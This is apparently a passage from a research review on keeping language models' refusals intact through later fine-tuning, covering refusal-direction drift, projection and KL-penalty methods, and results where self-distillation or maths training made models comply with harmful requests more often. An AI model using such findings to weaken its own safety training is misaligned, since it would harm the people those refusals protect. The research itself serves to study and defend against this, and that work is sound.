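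Some models also became less safe after reinforcement learning, which the average does not show. On the largest test, with 1,000 harmful requests, the only runs that became safer started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful replies 62.6% of the time before training. Among the chat models that Cho and colleagues trained on maths, the rate rose from 14.3% to 17.1% with 7 billion parameters and from 9.9% to 15.7% with 32 billion. The two 32-billion-parameter SFT models reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Reinforcement learning on maths therefore seems to do some damage, though less than SFT, and the results may not extend to rewards for helpfulness.

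Other evidence comes from safety training meant to preserve ability. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model on its own responses and largely avoids the losses seen with SFT, which include a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports a better balance of safety and reasoning, especially in small models.

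Training on a model's own answers can still damage harmlessness. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) starts with a safe model and repeatedly trains it to match the predictions it makes when given a harmless extra cue. Each new model becomes the teacher for the next round. The models complied with harmful requests more and more often, even though the training answers were safe. Keeping each model close to the previous one doesn't keep it close to the original after many rounds.

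To test harmlessness fairly, researchers could train copies of one chat model on the same everyday requests, each by a different method: on answers from outside sources, on answers selected from the model's own outputs, or with reinforcement learning. They would then compare how often equally helpful copies comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

### Can the protected directions move?

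Directions measured before training may become outdated as the weights change. Du and colleagues saw the refusal direction drift during fine-tuning, and the fourth-power law describes how training that initially moves the weights away from sensitive directions might later bend towards them. Limits on outputs don't have this problem, because they compare current outputs directly with the old ones.

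Developers can respond by measuring the directions again during training. Sun and colleagues tested this with DPO on Qwen:

| Directions measured again | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA not used | 1.57% | 63.2% | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| Never | 1.50% | 60.8% | 74.9% | 65.1% |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91% | 61.9% | 72.9% | 65.0% |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35% | 63.4% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
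| Every 2 steps | 3.49% | 59.9% | 72.4% | 80.6% |

Fixed directions did not protect the SimpleQA score, but measuring the directions every five steps kept it at its original level. However, MMLU was highest with fixed directions, and IFEval was lowest with the most frequent measurement. These results are some evidence that this approach preserves general ability, but they don't measure whether it would preserve refusals.

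Asif and Amiri keep their refusal directions fixed so that the target can't drift with the model. By the end of training, the model's refusal directions had drifted by 0.31 without the penalty and by 0.11 with it, on a scale where 0 means the same directions and 1 means perpendicular ones. A fixed target can therefore help hold the directions in place. If the directions are instead measured again after refusals have weakened, the new directions may preserve the weakened behaviour, just as projection left a at 1.2 in the two-weight model.

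To settle the question, researchers could train copies of a chat model on everyday instructions, protecting fixed directions in one copy, regularly updated directions in another and random directions in a third. They would need to measure refusals often and compare the copies at equal helpfulness. If protecting the fixed directions stopped working after a delay but protecting the updated ones kept working, the problem would be that the directions move during training, and measuring them again would solve it. If fixed directions worked just as well as updated ones, this movement would matter little in practice. If both failed even though the training updates avoided the measured directions, the method would be protecting the wrong directions or too few of them.

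### The cost to new learning

| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Sequential preference optimisation, α = 0.1 | Harmlessness reward of 1.18 instead of 2.29 when harmlessness came second |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Slightly less efficient learning of new image tasks |
| OGPSA | WildChat safety of 45.8% instead of 59.4% for Llama; 61% more training time in one SFT comparison |
| RefusalGuard | Task accuracy 1.7 to 3.7 points lower than with LoRA on ordinary data |

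These measures are too different to rank the methods. The KL penalty limits useful and harmful changes alike, and how much it limits them depends on β. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, but by only 2.7 when β = 1.

All these methods also depend on whoever does the later training. A company can require them in its own fine-tuning service, but someone who downloads an open model can leave them out. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the safety training itself. Their method, FRPO, trains a model so that its safety reward stays high as later training changes its outputs. When they fine-tuned the resulting Mistral and Qwen models on Alpaca, a moderate setting of FRPO preserved the safety reward best. Weakening the KL penalty during safety training helped make the safety gains more durable. A strong KL penalty may therefore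 protect what a model learned before safety training but leave its new refusals easier to undo.
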